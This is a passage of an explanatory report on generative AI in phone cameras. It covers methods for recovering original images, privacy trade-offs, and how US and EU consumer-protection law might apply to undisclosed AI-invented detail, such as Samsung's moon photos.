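For enlarged photos, the stored network hardly helps on average. A recovery program trained on that particular model's output could do almost as well without it. For text, stored data cut the squared error by a factor of about 2.5, because originals with different amounts of blur can all lead to the same sharp letters. The gap is largest for dark scenes, but part of it is error in overall brightness, because a program without stored data cannot tell how dark the original was. That error matters little to someone trying to read a sign.

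A reconstruction can also have a good average score and still contain a wrong letter. The network starts from the altered photo, so some of the invented detail will remain wherever its correction falls short. An insurer looking at the reconstruction would want to know how often its characters are right, but the paper doesn't give that rate.

Several practical questions are also open. Masud and colleagues used public image collections because camera makers rarely release the intermediate images their cameras produce. Tuning the decoder took about three seconds per photo on a desktop graphics processor, and they did not test it on a phone. They also left protection against tampering to others. Without a signature, a forger could replace the network with one that produces a false original.

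The earlier picture, which the paper calls "authentic", may already have been altered by AI. In the test on enlarged photos, the "authentic" version is the output of a neural network that enlarges pictures fourfold but lacks the training that rewards invented texture. In a real camera, it would be whatever the maker's software produced just before the step the maker chose to treat as generative. If a model had already added detail while merging frames, the recovered picture would include that detail as if it were original.

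### Masks and raw files

The mask that Punnappurath and colleagues proposed, a map of suspect pixels, is simpler than a recovery network. The camera makes it by comparing the picture before and after the generative step and flagging every pixel that changed by more than a set amount. As Masud and colleagues point out, the mask shows where a model may have invented something but not what was there before.

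With a low threshold, the mask will flag harmless sharpening all over the picture, but with a high one, it may miss the thin stroke that turns an "i" into an "l". When generative zoom redraws a whole scene, the mask might cover nearly everything and be no more useful than a label. The mask works best when a model has altered one part of an otherwise faithful photo, such as a face in a group.

Masud and colleagues also tried adding a mask to their own method. On 12-megapixel photos, this increased the stored data from 180 to 401 KB and lowered the accuracy from 35.12 to 30.28 dB. The result is evidence against using a mask to help reconstruct the original. The earlier proposal had a different purpose, and a person who wants to know whether to trust a number plate may need only the mask.

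Photographers who want an original can already save raw files on many cameras and phones. A raw file preserves much more than a JPEG, and comparing it with the finished photo can expose a later alteration. But a phone's raw file can itself contain invented content. It also usually lacks a signature from the sensor, and its owner needs suitable software to view it. Apple's digital negative is in effect a raw file without these weaknesses, but the photographer has to rely on Apple to develop it.

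### Storage, privacy and who may ask

The objection that originals take up too much storage is weaker if the camera keeps only what it needs to recover them. A 48-megapixel sensor that distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness produces about 60 MB of data per frame before compression, so ten thousand frames would need 600 GB, more than twice the capacity of the cheapest iPhone 18 Pro. The recovery networks for ten thousand photos would need only 1.8 GB. Masud and colleagues also tried storing the difference between the two versions as an ordinary compressed image, which needed 416 KB per photo to come close to their method's accuracy. Ten thousand photos would then need about 4 GB, still a small share of a modern phone's storage, and the camera would not have to train a network. Keeping originals only for photos on which a generative model ran would take even less space.

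Apple also limits the burden by discarding negatives once the owner has developed them. Gregory explains that the phone moves them to the deleted photos and erases them after 30 days unless the owner restores them. After that, the developed JPEG is the lasting original, and an expert who later doubted the development could no longer go back to the sensor data.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because people often alter pictures for good reasons. A parent may remove another family's child from a beach photo, and a woman hiding from a violent partner may erase a street sign. Gregory notes that the reference image still contains whatever the owner removes from the ordinary photo. The owner can choose not to share or develop that image, but only if they know it exists.

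One of Schneier's readers quoted a warning from Apple's support pages that a Reference mode photo shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever the zoom setting. Someone who zoomed in to keep a neighbour's house out of the picture could share a photo that shows it without realising. The serial number would also undo the anonymity that Apple built the rest of the system to protect.

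The recovery network poses less of this risk for later edits. It uses the photo as the camera saved it to reconstruct the picture from before the camera's own processing. If the owner later painted out a child in an editing app, the network would have little from which to rebuild the child. But the network would be stored in the file, so anyone who received the photo could use it, even without the owner's knowledge.

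For sound, keeping the unaltered recording works only in some cases. A phone that fills a gap in a call has no original of the missing sound to keep, because those packets never arrived. A hearing aid normally stores nothing, and keeping the unprocessed sound would mean recording everyone near the wearer. A voice recorder that removes noise could keep both versions, but the noise may include a private conversation nearby.

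The rule about who can see the original matters as much as the rule about keeping it. Makers could leave the original with the owner, as Google and Apple do, or attach it to the file for every recipient. Leaving it with the owner protects privacy better and seems the right default for family pictures. But it does little for a buyer who sees only an estate agent's enhanced photo of a roof, unless the buyer thinks to ask for the original and the agent agrees. Courts can order people to hand over evidence, but most disputes about a damp wall or a dented car never reach court. For commercial pictures like the agent's, a duty to produce the original on request would be reasonable, since the agent chose to publish the photo and the buyer may lose money by relying on it.

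A right to ask for the original can also turn into pressure to hand it over. If most phones kept originals, an insurer or employer could refuse to believe a photo without one, and anyone who withheld it would look dishonest even if it showed only a child's face. Apple's design reduces one form of this pressure, because strangers cannot tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. (Schneier's post states the opposite, and a reader corrected it from Apple's own text.) Apple does keep a private record linking photo identifiers to sensors, which it needs for revocation. The record contains no image data, but an authority that obtained it might be able to connect an anonymous picture with others from the same phone.

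## The view that hidden alteration deceives the buyer

Existing consumer law may already cover the worst cases without new duties on manufacturers to provide labels, signed records or stored originals. A company that promotes a phone for its zoom without disclosing that software invents the distant detail has arguably misled the buyer. On this view, lawmakers don't need to define generative alteration, because the wrong is leading the buyer to expect something the phone doesn't do.

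This approach can cover devices that AI laws miss. For example, a buyer of the Xerox scanners that swapped digits could complain that a scanner that changes numbers is not fit for scanning. The approach also applies to phones already on sale, whereas California's duty for cameras begins in 2028. Its main drawback is that consumer law protects the camera's buyer, but a false detail often harms someone else.

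### The two American tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has a separate test for each word. It set out the test for deception in a letter to Congress, in which the FTC (1983) summarised its earlier cases. The agency has to show three things:

1. A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead. Nobody has to prove that it actually misled anyone.
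2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

Advertisements can mislead by what they imply. The FTC judges the net impression of the whole ad, including its pictures. If reasonable people understand an ad in two ways, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority understood it that way. Sellers may exaggerate in ways that ordinary people don't take seriously. But the FTC refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in an ad for a television antenna, because the phrase made the seller's other inflated claims more believable.

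A seller's silence is harder to challenge as deceptive. An omission is deceptive only if it fails to correct a false belief that the ad, the product or the sale itself created. The FTC sometimes presumes that buyers hold the belief, but it can also require evidence. It dismissed one complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that customers assumed native Alaskans had made them by hand. A case about a phone camera could fail for the same reason. Many buyers probably assume that the details in a photo came through the lens, but the FTC's lawyers might need a survey to prove it.

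Sellers also need a reasonable basis for any objective claim. A company that advertised accurate detail at 100x zoom would therefore need tests of accuracy. The usual measures of picture quality would be poor evidence, since *Hallucination Score* found that they correlated only weakly with invented detail.

The FTC set out the unfairness test in a 1980 letter, and Congress later wrote it into the statute. The test can apply even if the seller misled nobody. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. The FTC explained in the letter that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm is not normally enough, but a small loss can count if it falls on many people.

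The FTC has already used unfairness as a ground for a disclosure rule much like one that cameras might need. Sellers of home insulation once had no standard way to measure how well it worked, so buyers could not compare products. In 1979 the FTC prescribed a test and made sellers disclose the result, known as the R-value. Phone buyers have a similar problem, because a "100x" zoom figure gives the magnification but not the point at which the phone stops merging recorded detail and starts generating it. A rule modelled on the R-value could require every maker to publish that point, as Google does by stating that the Pixel uses a generative model beyond 30x.

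### The European rules

Article 6 of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans misleading actions. A trader's action is misleading if it deceives, or is likely to deceive, the average consumer about matters such as a product's main characteristics or "the results to be expected from its use". The deception must also be likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Even factually correct information can break the rule because of how the trader presents it.

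Article 7 bans misleading omissions. A trader may not leave out, hide or obscure material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or provide it too late. Authorities must consider the limited space in an advertisement and any steps the trader took to inform people elsewhere. A six-second video advertisement therefore does not have to explain a diffusion model if the product page does so clearly.

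The rule covers decisions to keep a product as well as to buy it, so a company could break it by explaining its generative zoom only after customers can no longer return the phone. The average consumer is someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and national courts may judge for themselves how such a person would react. That could make a case about a company's silence easier to bring than in the United States, where the FTC may need a survey.

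European buyers also have a claim against the shop. Under a 2019 directive on the sale of goods, a product must have the qualities that a buyer can reasonably expect, taking its advertising into account, and the seller is liable for at least two years. A buyer who proved that the zoom fell short could ask for a repair and, if that failed, a lower price or a refund. How a shop would repair a camera that works as designed is less clear, but a software update that let the owner turn off the generative step might be enough.

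### Hidden behaviour in cars, phones and televisions

Regulators have punished companies for concealing how a product's software behaves. The best-known cases involved the FTC, a group of US states, Italy's competition authority (AGCM) and France's consumer-protection directorate (DGCCRF).

| Case | What the company did | Legal theory | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen, US, 2016 | Sold more than 550,000 diesel cars as clean, with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them | FTC: deceptive claims about low emissions, legal compliance and resale value | Settlements that returned more than $9.5 billion to buyers |
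| Vizio, US, 2017 | Collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million televisions | FTC and New Jersey: unfair tracking and deceptive description of the feature | $2.2 million, deletion of old data, consent for future tracking |
| Apple, Italy, 2018 | Pressed iPhone 6 owners to install updates that could cause shutdowns or slow the phone; gave too little information about batteries | AGCM: unfair commercial practices | Two fines of €5 million |
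| Samsung, Italy, 2018 | Pressed Galaxy Note 4 owners to install software meant for a newer model, which caused malfunctions | AGCM: unfair commercial practices | Fine of €5 million |
| Apple, France, 2020 | Did not tell iPhone owners that updates could slow phones with old batteries | DGCCRF: misleading practice by omission | €25 million and a public notice on Apple's website |
| Apple, US states, 2020 | Concealed the battery problem and the slowing | State consumer-protection laws | $113 million and promises of clearer information |

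Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only in the tests that regulators used to judge them. Generative zoom has a similar effect, though without a similar intent. People judge a camera by its pictures, and invented detail looks as good as real detail. But some of Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, whereas no law limits invented detail in a photo and no official test measures it. The FTC could compare Volkswagen's advertising with measured emissions, but a case about zoom would first have to establish what the advertising promised.

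The Apple cases are a closer comparison for silence. Apple slowed the phones to stop worn batteries from shutting them down without warning, which was a respectable reason. The French authority still objected because owners did not know about the slowing, and it did not need to find that Apple had made a false statement. Good intentions would therefore not be a complete defence in France for a phone maker that sharpened a distant sign without telling owners.

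The two cases differ in the harm they cause. Apple made a product that people already owned work less well, and some owners replaced the whole phone when a new battery would have solved the problem, whereas the owner of a camera that embellishes usually gets a picture they like better. The comparison becomes stronger if a maker adds a generative step to an existing camera through an update. Someone who bought the phone for faithful pictures would then have lost something, perhaps without noticing. In 2024 the EU expanded its list of practices that are always unfair to include withholding information that an update will worsen how a device works. But an owner who wanted accuracy and one who wanted prettier pictures would disagree about whether adding a generative step made the camera worse.

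The Italian fine against Samsung shows that the company's software updates fall under the same law, but it has little other bearing on moon photos because it did not concern cameras. The American settlement with Apple is a more useful model for a remedy. It required Apple to provide truthful information about battery performance on its website, in update notes and in the phone's settings. Requiring similar disclosures about zoom would inform people when they use the camera, which a product page does not.

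Vizio's televisions had a setting called "Smart Interactivity", which the company described as enabling programme offers and suggestions, without mentioning that it tracked what owners watched. Owners could switch the setting off, but they had no reason to. The FTC treated the description as deceptive, so a maker who gives a feature that alters recordings an agreeable name and an off switch should not assume that this counts as disclosure.

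But Vizio took data from its customers about what they watched, whereas a camera that invents a crater takes nothing from its owner. Even in Vizio's case, the injury was hard to value. Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chair, supported the settlement but wanted the agency to examine more rigorously what counts as substantial injury when a company misuses information. Vizio paid about 20 cents per television, while Volkswagen returned roughly $17,000 per car. If the loss from invented detail is only cents, a case would mainly change what manufacturers say.

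The FTC would also have more trouble recovering money for consumers today. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not obtain refunds under the provision it had relied on for decades, including against Volkswagen. It can still seek court orders against deceptive advertising and, for some kinds of misconduct, refunds through slower procedures. State authorities and private buyers can sue under state laws, many of which prohibit much the same conduct.

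### Advertising pictures that the phone did not take

Phone makers have repeatedly advertised their cameras with pictures taken on better ones. In 2016 Huawei posted a photo that appeared to show what its P9 could do. The Next Web reported that the file's metadata listed a Canon camera and lens worth about $4,500, and that Huawei admitted it should have been clearer. Fortune (2018) reported that an actor's Instagram post had revealed that an ad for Huawei's Nova 3i was shot with a professional camera, and that Nokia had used a professional video rig for part of a 2012 ad for the Lumia 920. Nokia denied intending to mislead and reshot the material.

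The practice continued after cameras began using generative AI. PetaPixel's *Nothing Used Stock Photos to Advertise the Phone 3's Camera* (2025) traced sample pictures on shop demonstration phones to photographers who had licensed them through a stock library. One of them, Henry Han, had taken his picture with a Sony camera and had never used a phone made by Nothing. A co-founder of Nothing apologised and said the demonstration units had contained placeholder images. All these episodes embarrassed the company involved, but none led to a reported fine.

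The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a case in which the dashcam seller Next Base ran an ad showing a wet night scene with every number plate easy to read. The text promised "a clear view of your surroundings, even at night". The picture was a stock photo to which Next Base had added the legible plates. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, a self-regulatory body that can order a company to withdraw an ad but cannot fine it, considered that consumers would believe the company's cameras had taken the picture.

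The ASA also ruled against an advertisement for Pixelup, an app that enhances old photos with AI. The ad showed an extremely blurry picture beside a much sharper version. The developer did not substantively answer the complaint that the app could not improve pictures that much.

Apple fared better with its claim that the iPhone X took "studio-quality portraits". Clearcast, which checks British television ads before broadcast, told the ASA that the phrase was not a measurable term and that the ad made the added lighting effects obvious. The regulator accepted that a phone owner lacks many of the tools in a real studio, but found the ad acceptable because the images were "a true reflection of the capabilities of the iPhone X’s camera" (quoted in PetaPixel, *Apple CAN Claim the iPhone X Shoots ‘Studio-Quality Portraits’*, 2018).

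All these disputes were about whether the product could produce the picture in the ad. A generative camera can pass that test easily. Suppose a dashcam used a model to sharpen blurred number plates. Its maker could run the same advertisement as Next Base with a picture the camera had really produced, and every buyer would get equally legible plates, but some would show another car's number. A regulator could object to that advertisement only by finding that "legible" implies "correct". For a dashcam this seems beyond dispute, since people buy one to have evidence after a collision.

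An older principle in American law would support this view. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a television commercial in which shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough to shave it. The advertiser had used loose sand on plexiglass. The cream could soften real sandpaper enough to shave after about 80 minutes of soaking, but the Court held that viewers had been promised proof they could see for themselves and had not received it. In another case from that decade, the FTC objected to commercials that demonstrated the clarity of car windows by filming through an open one.

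A zoom advertisement is also a demonstration, since a sharp picture of something far away is meant to convince viewers that the camera can capture detail at that distance. If a model supplied the detail, the picture is real output from the phone but poor evidence of what its lens can capture. *Colgate-Palmolive* establishes that a demonstration can deceive even when the product would deliver what it appears to show. It does not settle whether a zoom advertisement deceives, because the commercial in that case faked what happened in front of the viewer, while a generative phone shows its true result.

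### The moon advertisement under the FTC's test

Samsung's moon photos are a good test of the theory because the company promoted the zoom that took them. According to SlashGear's *Samsung Under Fire From Users For Exaggerated Space Zoom Photo Features*, Samsung's advertising suggested that the phone could capture enough information for detailed shots of the moon with sharp craters.

The ad's claim is likely misleading. Buyers can read it in at least two ways. One reading is that the phone produces an attractive, detailed picture of the moon, which is true. Another is that the lens and sensor record the craters, so the phone should do as well with any distant subject. The Reddit test on a blurred moon is strong evidence against this second reading.

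Physics limits the second claim too. A lens cannot separate two points closer together than an angle of about 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of light and D is the width of the opening. For green light (550 nanometres) and an opening of 5 millimetres, a plausible size for a long phone lens, the angle is about 0.00013 radians, or roughly 50 kilometres at the moon's distance of 384,000 kilometres. Such a lens can record the moon's dark plains and some trace of the largest craters, which are at least about twice that width. Crisp detail much finer than this must come from a source other than the lens. Samsung could fairly reply that its phones do record much of the real moon, and that the enhancement only makes it clearer.

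The manufacturer's better defence is that the added craters match the real moon, so a buyer who wants a picture of the moon gets one. This defence should probably succeed if the advertisement promised only that. It does not answer a buyer who took the moon picture as an example of what the zoom could do, because the same model cannot reliably fill in the words on a distant sign.

The FTC would have to show that a significant minority of reasonable buyers drew that broader conclusion. A survey could test this by showing one group the original ad and another group a version stating that AI adds lunar detail. No published survey of this kind exists for Samsung's ad, but suppose 40 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second believed that the lens had captured all the craters. The missing notice would then account for the difference of 25 percentage points, which would give the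 FTC a respectable case.

The answer may also depend on the year. When the Galaxy S21 introduced moon recognition in 2021, few buyers had reason to suspect that a phone would treat the moon differently from other objects in the sky. By 2026, after years of publicity about AI in cameras, Samsung could more plausibly argue that reasonable people expect some invention in a 100x photo. The FTC considers how familiar the public is with a product, so widespread suspicion of phone photos could make a deception claim harder to win.

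Materiality is probably the easiest part of a deception case for the FTC to establish. The FTC presumes that a claim matters to buyers if it concerns a product's central characteristics, such as performance, or if the company intended to imply it. Few people buy a phone mainly to photograph the moon, but Samsung used long zoom to promote its most expensive phones. To argue that the claim was immaterial, the company would have to explain why it advertised a feature that didn't matter to buyers. The FTC takes buyers' preferences as given, so they would not need a good reason to prefer optical detail to generated detail.

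Samsung's strongest evidence is that it told people about the enhancement and the off switch on its support page and in a statement to PetaPixel.

These facts help Samsung less than they seem to. The company published its fuller English-language account in March 2023, more than two years after the Galaxy S21 went on sale, and a support page mainly reaches people who already own the phone. Under the 1983 test, honest information on a label or at the point of sale does not necessarily cure a misleading ad, and a seller can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Samsung also describes the process mildly, as removing noise and enhancing details, so someone could read the page carefully without learning that the model can produce a crater the camera never recorded.

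An off switch resembles a money-back guarantee, because it lets a dissatisfied customer undo the effect but doesn't correct the belief that led to the purchase. The FTC does not accept such a guarantee as a defence, although it may consider whether the seller has honoured it when deciding whether to sue. An agency with limited staff could likewise reasonably decide not to sue Samsung because users can turn the feature off.

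A deception claim about the moon ad would be reasonable but far from certain to succeed. It would depend on whether buyers took the ad as a promise about zoom in general. An unfairness claim would be weaker, since the loss to each buyer is small, many owners enjoy the pictures, and those who know about the switch can avoid the effect. Both claims would be much stronger against a company that advertised its zoom for reading distant signs or number plates and did not disclose that a model redrew them.

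Google discloses its generative zoom on its product pages, so a buyer who has read them would struggle to claim that the company concealed it.

### When the owner is content and someone else is misled

Sometimes the buyer and the victim are the same person. A driver might photograph the plate of a car leaving the scene of a collision and give the police the wrong number because the phone redrew a digit. The driver bought the phone and was harmed by relying on its picture, so consumer law fits this case well. The driver would still have to discover the error and show that the maker's advertising or silence had misled them.

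The law fits less well when the owner passes the picture on. An insurer might reject a claim because a neighbour's camera added a nonexistent dent to the photo, yet neither the insurer nor the policyholder bought that camera. The maker's duties under the European directive concern its dealings with its own customers, and the directive does not protect businesses such as the insurer.

A trader who uses a picture to sell something must not mislead buyers, even by accident. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading statement is unfair even if the trader took proper care. The case concerned a travel agency that had wrongly promised exclusive rooms after hotels assured it that the rooms were available to nobody else. By the same reasoning, an estate agent could be responsible for a photo of a house in which the phone had repaired broken roof tiles without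 telling the agent. Businesses would then have a good reason to demand clear information from phone makers, and their demands might achieve more than complaints from individual owners.

In the United States, the FTC sometimes pursues companies that give others the means to deceive. In 2024 it did this with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews with invented facts. The agency set aside its order against the company in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The FTC is therefore unlikely to hold a camera maker responsible for pictures that owners share in good faith.

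### The FTC's 2026 proposal and the absence of a ruling

The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), open for comment until 31 July 2026, bears directly on generative cameras, though the agency had chatbots and politics in mind. Under the draft, as Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) summarise it, a company may deceive users if it markets an AI system as giving the most accurate answer it can but secretly designs it to put another goal first. The draft does not target ordinary hallucinations that result from technical limits.

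Engineers deliberately choose another goal over accuracy when they train a model to produce sharp, natural-looking pictures even though this increases its average error. Phone makers would naturally describe an invented digit as a technical limit, but the draft's reasoning would apply to a maker that advertised true detail without mentioning that choice.

An undisclosed preference for crisp fur would probably fall outside the draft's purpose. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) described systems that companies distort for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and making fur look crisp is not an ideological objective. The FTC also attacked Colorado's AI law and linked the proposal to an executive order by President Trump. Both commissioners who voted supported the proposal. Even if the FTC adopts the draft, it will be a statement of enforcement policy and will not create a new duty.

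Two critics nevertheless accept the part most relevant to cameras. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argued that some of the draft departs from the agency's established method, but agreed that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its designers pursued aims materially different from those users would expect. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) denied that the FTC has authority to dictate what AI systems produce, but supported action against deceptive claims about "verifiable product performance". One can verify whether a zoom records or generates the letters on a sign, so a camera case would avoid most of the free speech argument.

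The draft's standard for disclosure is also stricter than current practice in phones. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a notice must be more prominent and persistent the further a product departs from what users expect, and a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough. People are more confident that a camera records what is in front of it than that a chatbot is right, so a line in an "About" panel would probably not meet that standard for generative zoom.

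These arguments have not yet been tested on a phone camera. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly held a phone maker liable for AI-generated detail in its photos, and no complaint about it had led to a reported settlement. Samsung's moon photos drew accusations of misleading advertising, as Android Authority's *Samsung in hot soup over 'fake' moon shots* (2023) reported, but no known penalty.

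Recent lawsuits about similar devices concern other matters. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* discusses a consolidated case about how Meta's camera glasses handle personal footage. The case includes a proposed class of people whom the glasses recorded without their knowledge. In October, *Apple class action alleges false Wi-Fi 7 advertising* (Richards, 2026) reported a suit claiming that recent iPhones lack two features that define the wireless standard. A buyer can check such a claim against a published specification, but no specification sets out how much of a 100x photo must come from the lens. An owner who has only the finished picture may never find out that there are grounds for complaint.

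## Where correction ends and invention begins

A deception case over a zoom advertisement would depend on whether the phone records distant detail or generates it. Most of the other duties above depend on the same distinction. Lawmakers, standards bodies and manufacturers distinguish correcting a picture from inventing part of it, but they use different tests, sometimes more than one in the same document.

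There are five main candidates. A recording contains invention if:

1. Technique: a generative model produced some of it.
2. Source: it shows a detail that the sensor data do not determine, because a scene without that detail could have produced the same data.
3. Meaning: someone relying on it would reach a different conclusion from the one they would have reached by seeing the scene.
4. Expectation: the device did something that a reasonable user would not expect of it.
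5. Intent: the person recording set out to make something other than a record of the scene.

Google's label for long-zoom photos follows the technique test, because the phone adds it when its generative model has run. The EU's exception for standard editing relies mainly on meaning. So does one part of the C2PA standard, which defines an "editorial transformation" as a change to the intent or meaning of the content. The standard gives scaling as an example of a non-editorial change, but that example fits poorly when a phone enlarges a picture by redrawing it. Samsung's distinction between capturing a moment and creating something new is a test of intent.

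Taken literally, the source test would cover every digital photo, because demosaicing estimates part of each pixel's color. A workable version would ignore details too small to see, or estimates that are very unlikely to be wrong.

### Six photographs

Suppose a phone does each of the following without being asked:

- merges a burst of frames to brighten a dark street, using no generative model
- adds sharp craters to a blurred picture of the real moon
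- redraws a stranger's face at 100x zoom with a generative model
- enlarges a number plate with a generative model and gets a character wrong
- builds a group photo from each person's best face in a burst
- removes a passer-by and fills the gap with a generated wall.

The fifth case already exists in a product. Google says the Pixel 10's Auto Best Take feature starts when the phone detects a group photo, examines up to 150 frames in a few seconds, and blends several if no single frame is good enough. The third case should not happen on a Pixel that detects the person, because Google says it does not apply its zoom model to people.

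The table shows whether each picture contains invention under each test.

| Picture | Technique | Source | Meaning | Expectation | Intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night street | No | No | Only if brightness matters | No | No |
| Real moon | Depends on the model | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Face at 100x | Yes | Yes | If someone needs to recognise the person | Yes | No |
| Wrong number plate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
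| Best faces | Depends on the blending | No, except at the joins | Only if the exact moment matters | Disputed | No |
| Missing passer-by | Yes | Yes | Only if the passer-by matters | Yes | No |

Under the intent test, none of the six cases counts as invention, because in each one the owner wanted a picture of what was there. The test may suit editing apps, but it is a poor way to decide when processing at capture must be disclosed. A maker that labels only the changes its customers ask for is in effect using this test.

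Four of the five tests give the same result for the number plate. It is a good example of harm, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the tests.

Samsung's moon photos show how the technique test and the source test differ. Samsung calls its enhancement engine "deep learning" and has not said whether the model is generative. Under the technique test, the duty to disclose depends on that detail, and a company could avoid it by describing its model differently. The source test covers the craters whichever kind of model produced them, because a blurred disc on a monitor could have produced the same sensor data. One could object that the sensor data do determine the craters when combined with the phone's information about the moon's appearance. That is true as long as the phone has correctly recognised the moon, so the objection depends on how reliable the recognition is.

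The night street example shows that a photo can mislead even when all the light in it reached the sensor. Suppose there is a dispute over whether a driver could have seen a pedestrian on an unlit road. A night-mode photo taken from the driver's position might clearly show the kerb, the crossing and a person's dark coat, but anyone who took it as a guide to what the driver saw would be wrong. The meaning test detects this problem, which the source test misses. The moon photo is the reverse case because its craters are invented but lead nobody to a false belief about the moon.

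Every face in the group photo is real, but the group never looked like that. Applying the source test to each detail separately misses this. The test could also require that the sensor recorded the whole arrangement at one time, but that would flag panoramas and many night shots, which also combine different moments.

The passer-by raises a similar problem. If the stranger walked on during the burst, the phone could fill the gap with wall it recorded a second later. Every visible detail would come from the sensor, with nothing generated by a model, but the photo would omit a person who was there. A rule based on the source of added detail therefore needs a separate provision for removals. A removal can also be accidental, as when a generative upscaler lost the strap of a bag in one example from Masud and colleagues.

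Expectations are the hardest to determine, because they change with publicity and differ between people. A Pixel owner may know that the phone swaps faces, while the grandmother she sends the picture to does not. For deep fakes, the European Commission considers who is likely to see the content and gives particular weight to children, older people and others who know less about AI. That is sensible for a rule meant to protect viewers, but a phone maker cannot know who will see a picture.

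### Applying the EU exception and the IPTC terms

The two tests that camera makers are most likely to have to apply, the EU exception and IPTC's source types, give quite different results.

| Picture | Under the EU exception | IPTC source type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Night street | Exempt, unless extreme lightening changes the meaning | Computational capture |
| Real moon | Probably exempt, because the subject and its meaning stay the same | Depends on whether the model is generative |
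| Face at 100x | No answer in advance: sharpening is exempt, but substantial facial modification is not | Edited using generative AI |
| Wrong number plate | Needs a mark, though a correct plate from the same software may not | Edited using generative AI, whether right or wrong |
| Best faces | Probably needs a mark, as a face replacement and a composite | Composite of captured elements, or computational capture |
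| Missing passer-by | Exempt unless the removal changes the meaning | Edited using generative AI |

The European Commission's examples are mostly names of operations, and one picture can match both exempt entries and entries that require a mark. A phone that cleans up a dim party photo and swaps in better faces performs exempt operations, such as noise reduction and pixel filling "for enhanced clarity", but it also makes a composite that changes how people appear. The more specific entry should presumably apply, in which case the picture needs a mark, but the guidelines contain no such rule.

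For deep fakes, the Commission counts removing a passer-by as a minor change, but it warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images may affect how people judge them. The same automatic removal could therefore be harmless in a holiday photo but serious in a news photo of a protest, and the phone would need a way to distinguish between them when the photo is taken.

IPTC's terms are easier to apply because most of them depend on technique. Its *Digital Source Type* formally defines computational capture as the automatic merging of several frames with signal processing or "non-generative AI". This is narrower than IPTC's announcement about the Pixel 10 suggested, and a maker that follows it cannot use the term for generative zoom. The term "edited using generative AI" fits better because it includes any correction or enhancement by a generative model, whether or not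 a person asked for it.

The term "algorithmically-altered media" undoes some of this clarity. It covers changes such as sharpening and noise reduction that leave the main content alone and that a person "initiated or configured". IPTC's user guide gives the example of a denoising feature that "may or may not use Generative AI", so the test is something close to meaning rather than technique. A maker of a generative night mode could argue that the owner configured it by leaving it on, and choose this milder term. The terms can also overlap, and the web vocabulary Schema.org, which reproduces them in *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, does not declare them mutually exclusive in general.

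IPTC's terms usually give a definite answer, but they put a correct number plate and a false one in the same category. The EU exception treats the two plates differently, but only someone who already knows the correct number can tell which is which.

### The dispute over the meaning of "deep fake"

Meding and Sorge (2024), two German specialists in law and computing, identified many of these difficulties in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* before the European Commission wrote its guidelines. They followed a digital photo from the sensor through ordinary corrections to AI editing, and concluded that the AI Act does not adequately specify where legitimate processing ends and manipulation begins.

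They thought that an enhanced moon photo was not in itself a deep fake, since it shows the actual moon and comes closer to what people see than an unprocessed photo does. But they noticed that sharpening only the moon could mislead viewers, who may assume that everything in the picture is equally detailed. A distant tower that the lens could not resolve would then seem to have smooth walls.

Google's Best Take troubled them more. It can add a smile from another frame taken within about ten seconds of the rest of the photo, so most people would probably still call the result authentic. But a mood can change in ten seconds. Someone might have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke about them, and the edited photo would show that person enjoying it.

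Meding and Sorge also asked whether Best Take could count as standard editing. Combining several frames doesn't rule that out, because panoramas do the same and nobody finds them suspicious. Using AI doesn't rule it out either, because the AI Act's exception for standard editing would be pointless if any use of AI were enough to lose it. In their view, the feature differs because it targets one part of the picture and chooses it for a person's facial expression. They concluded that such a feature can produce deep fakes that the exception does not cover.

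Their sharpest objection concerned the word "or" in the exception, which applies to systems that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". Read literally, the exception would cover a system that made only a small change to the data, even if that changed the meaning substantially. To show the problem, they made two altered versions of a photo. One added a stylised pistol, and the other slightly changed the brightness around a hand. Both differed from the original by the same average amount, a root mean squared difference of 1.83.

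A wrong character on a number plate can be smaller still. Suppose it changes 150 pixels in a 12-megapixel photo by 200 levels each, on a scale of 0 to 255. The root mean squared difference across the whole photo is

√(150 × 200² / 12,000,000) ≈ 0.7.

Brightening the entire photo by one level gives a difference of 1, though nobody would notice the change. Meding and Sorge recommended deleting the reference to input data and keeping only the test of meaning.

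The 2026 guidelines answer several of their objections:

| Objection | Answer in the guidelines |
| --- | --- |
| A small change to the data might excuse a large change of meaning | A significant change to either one is substantial, so the pistol needs a mark |
| Article 50(2) might cover only generating content, not manipulating it | It covers both |
| The Act does not define standard editing | The guidelines provide a definition and examples; they do not name Best Take, but replacing a face needs a mark |
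| Providers and deployers might both have to label the same picture | Both duties can apply, and a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark |
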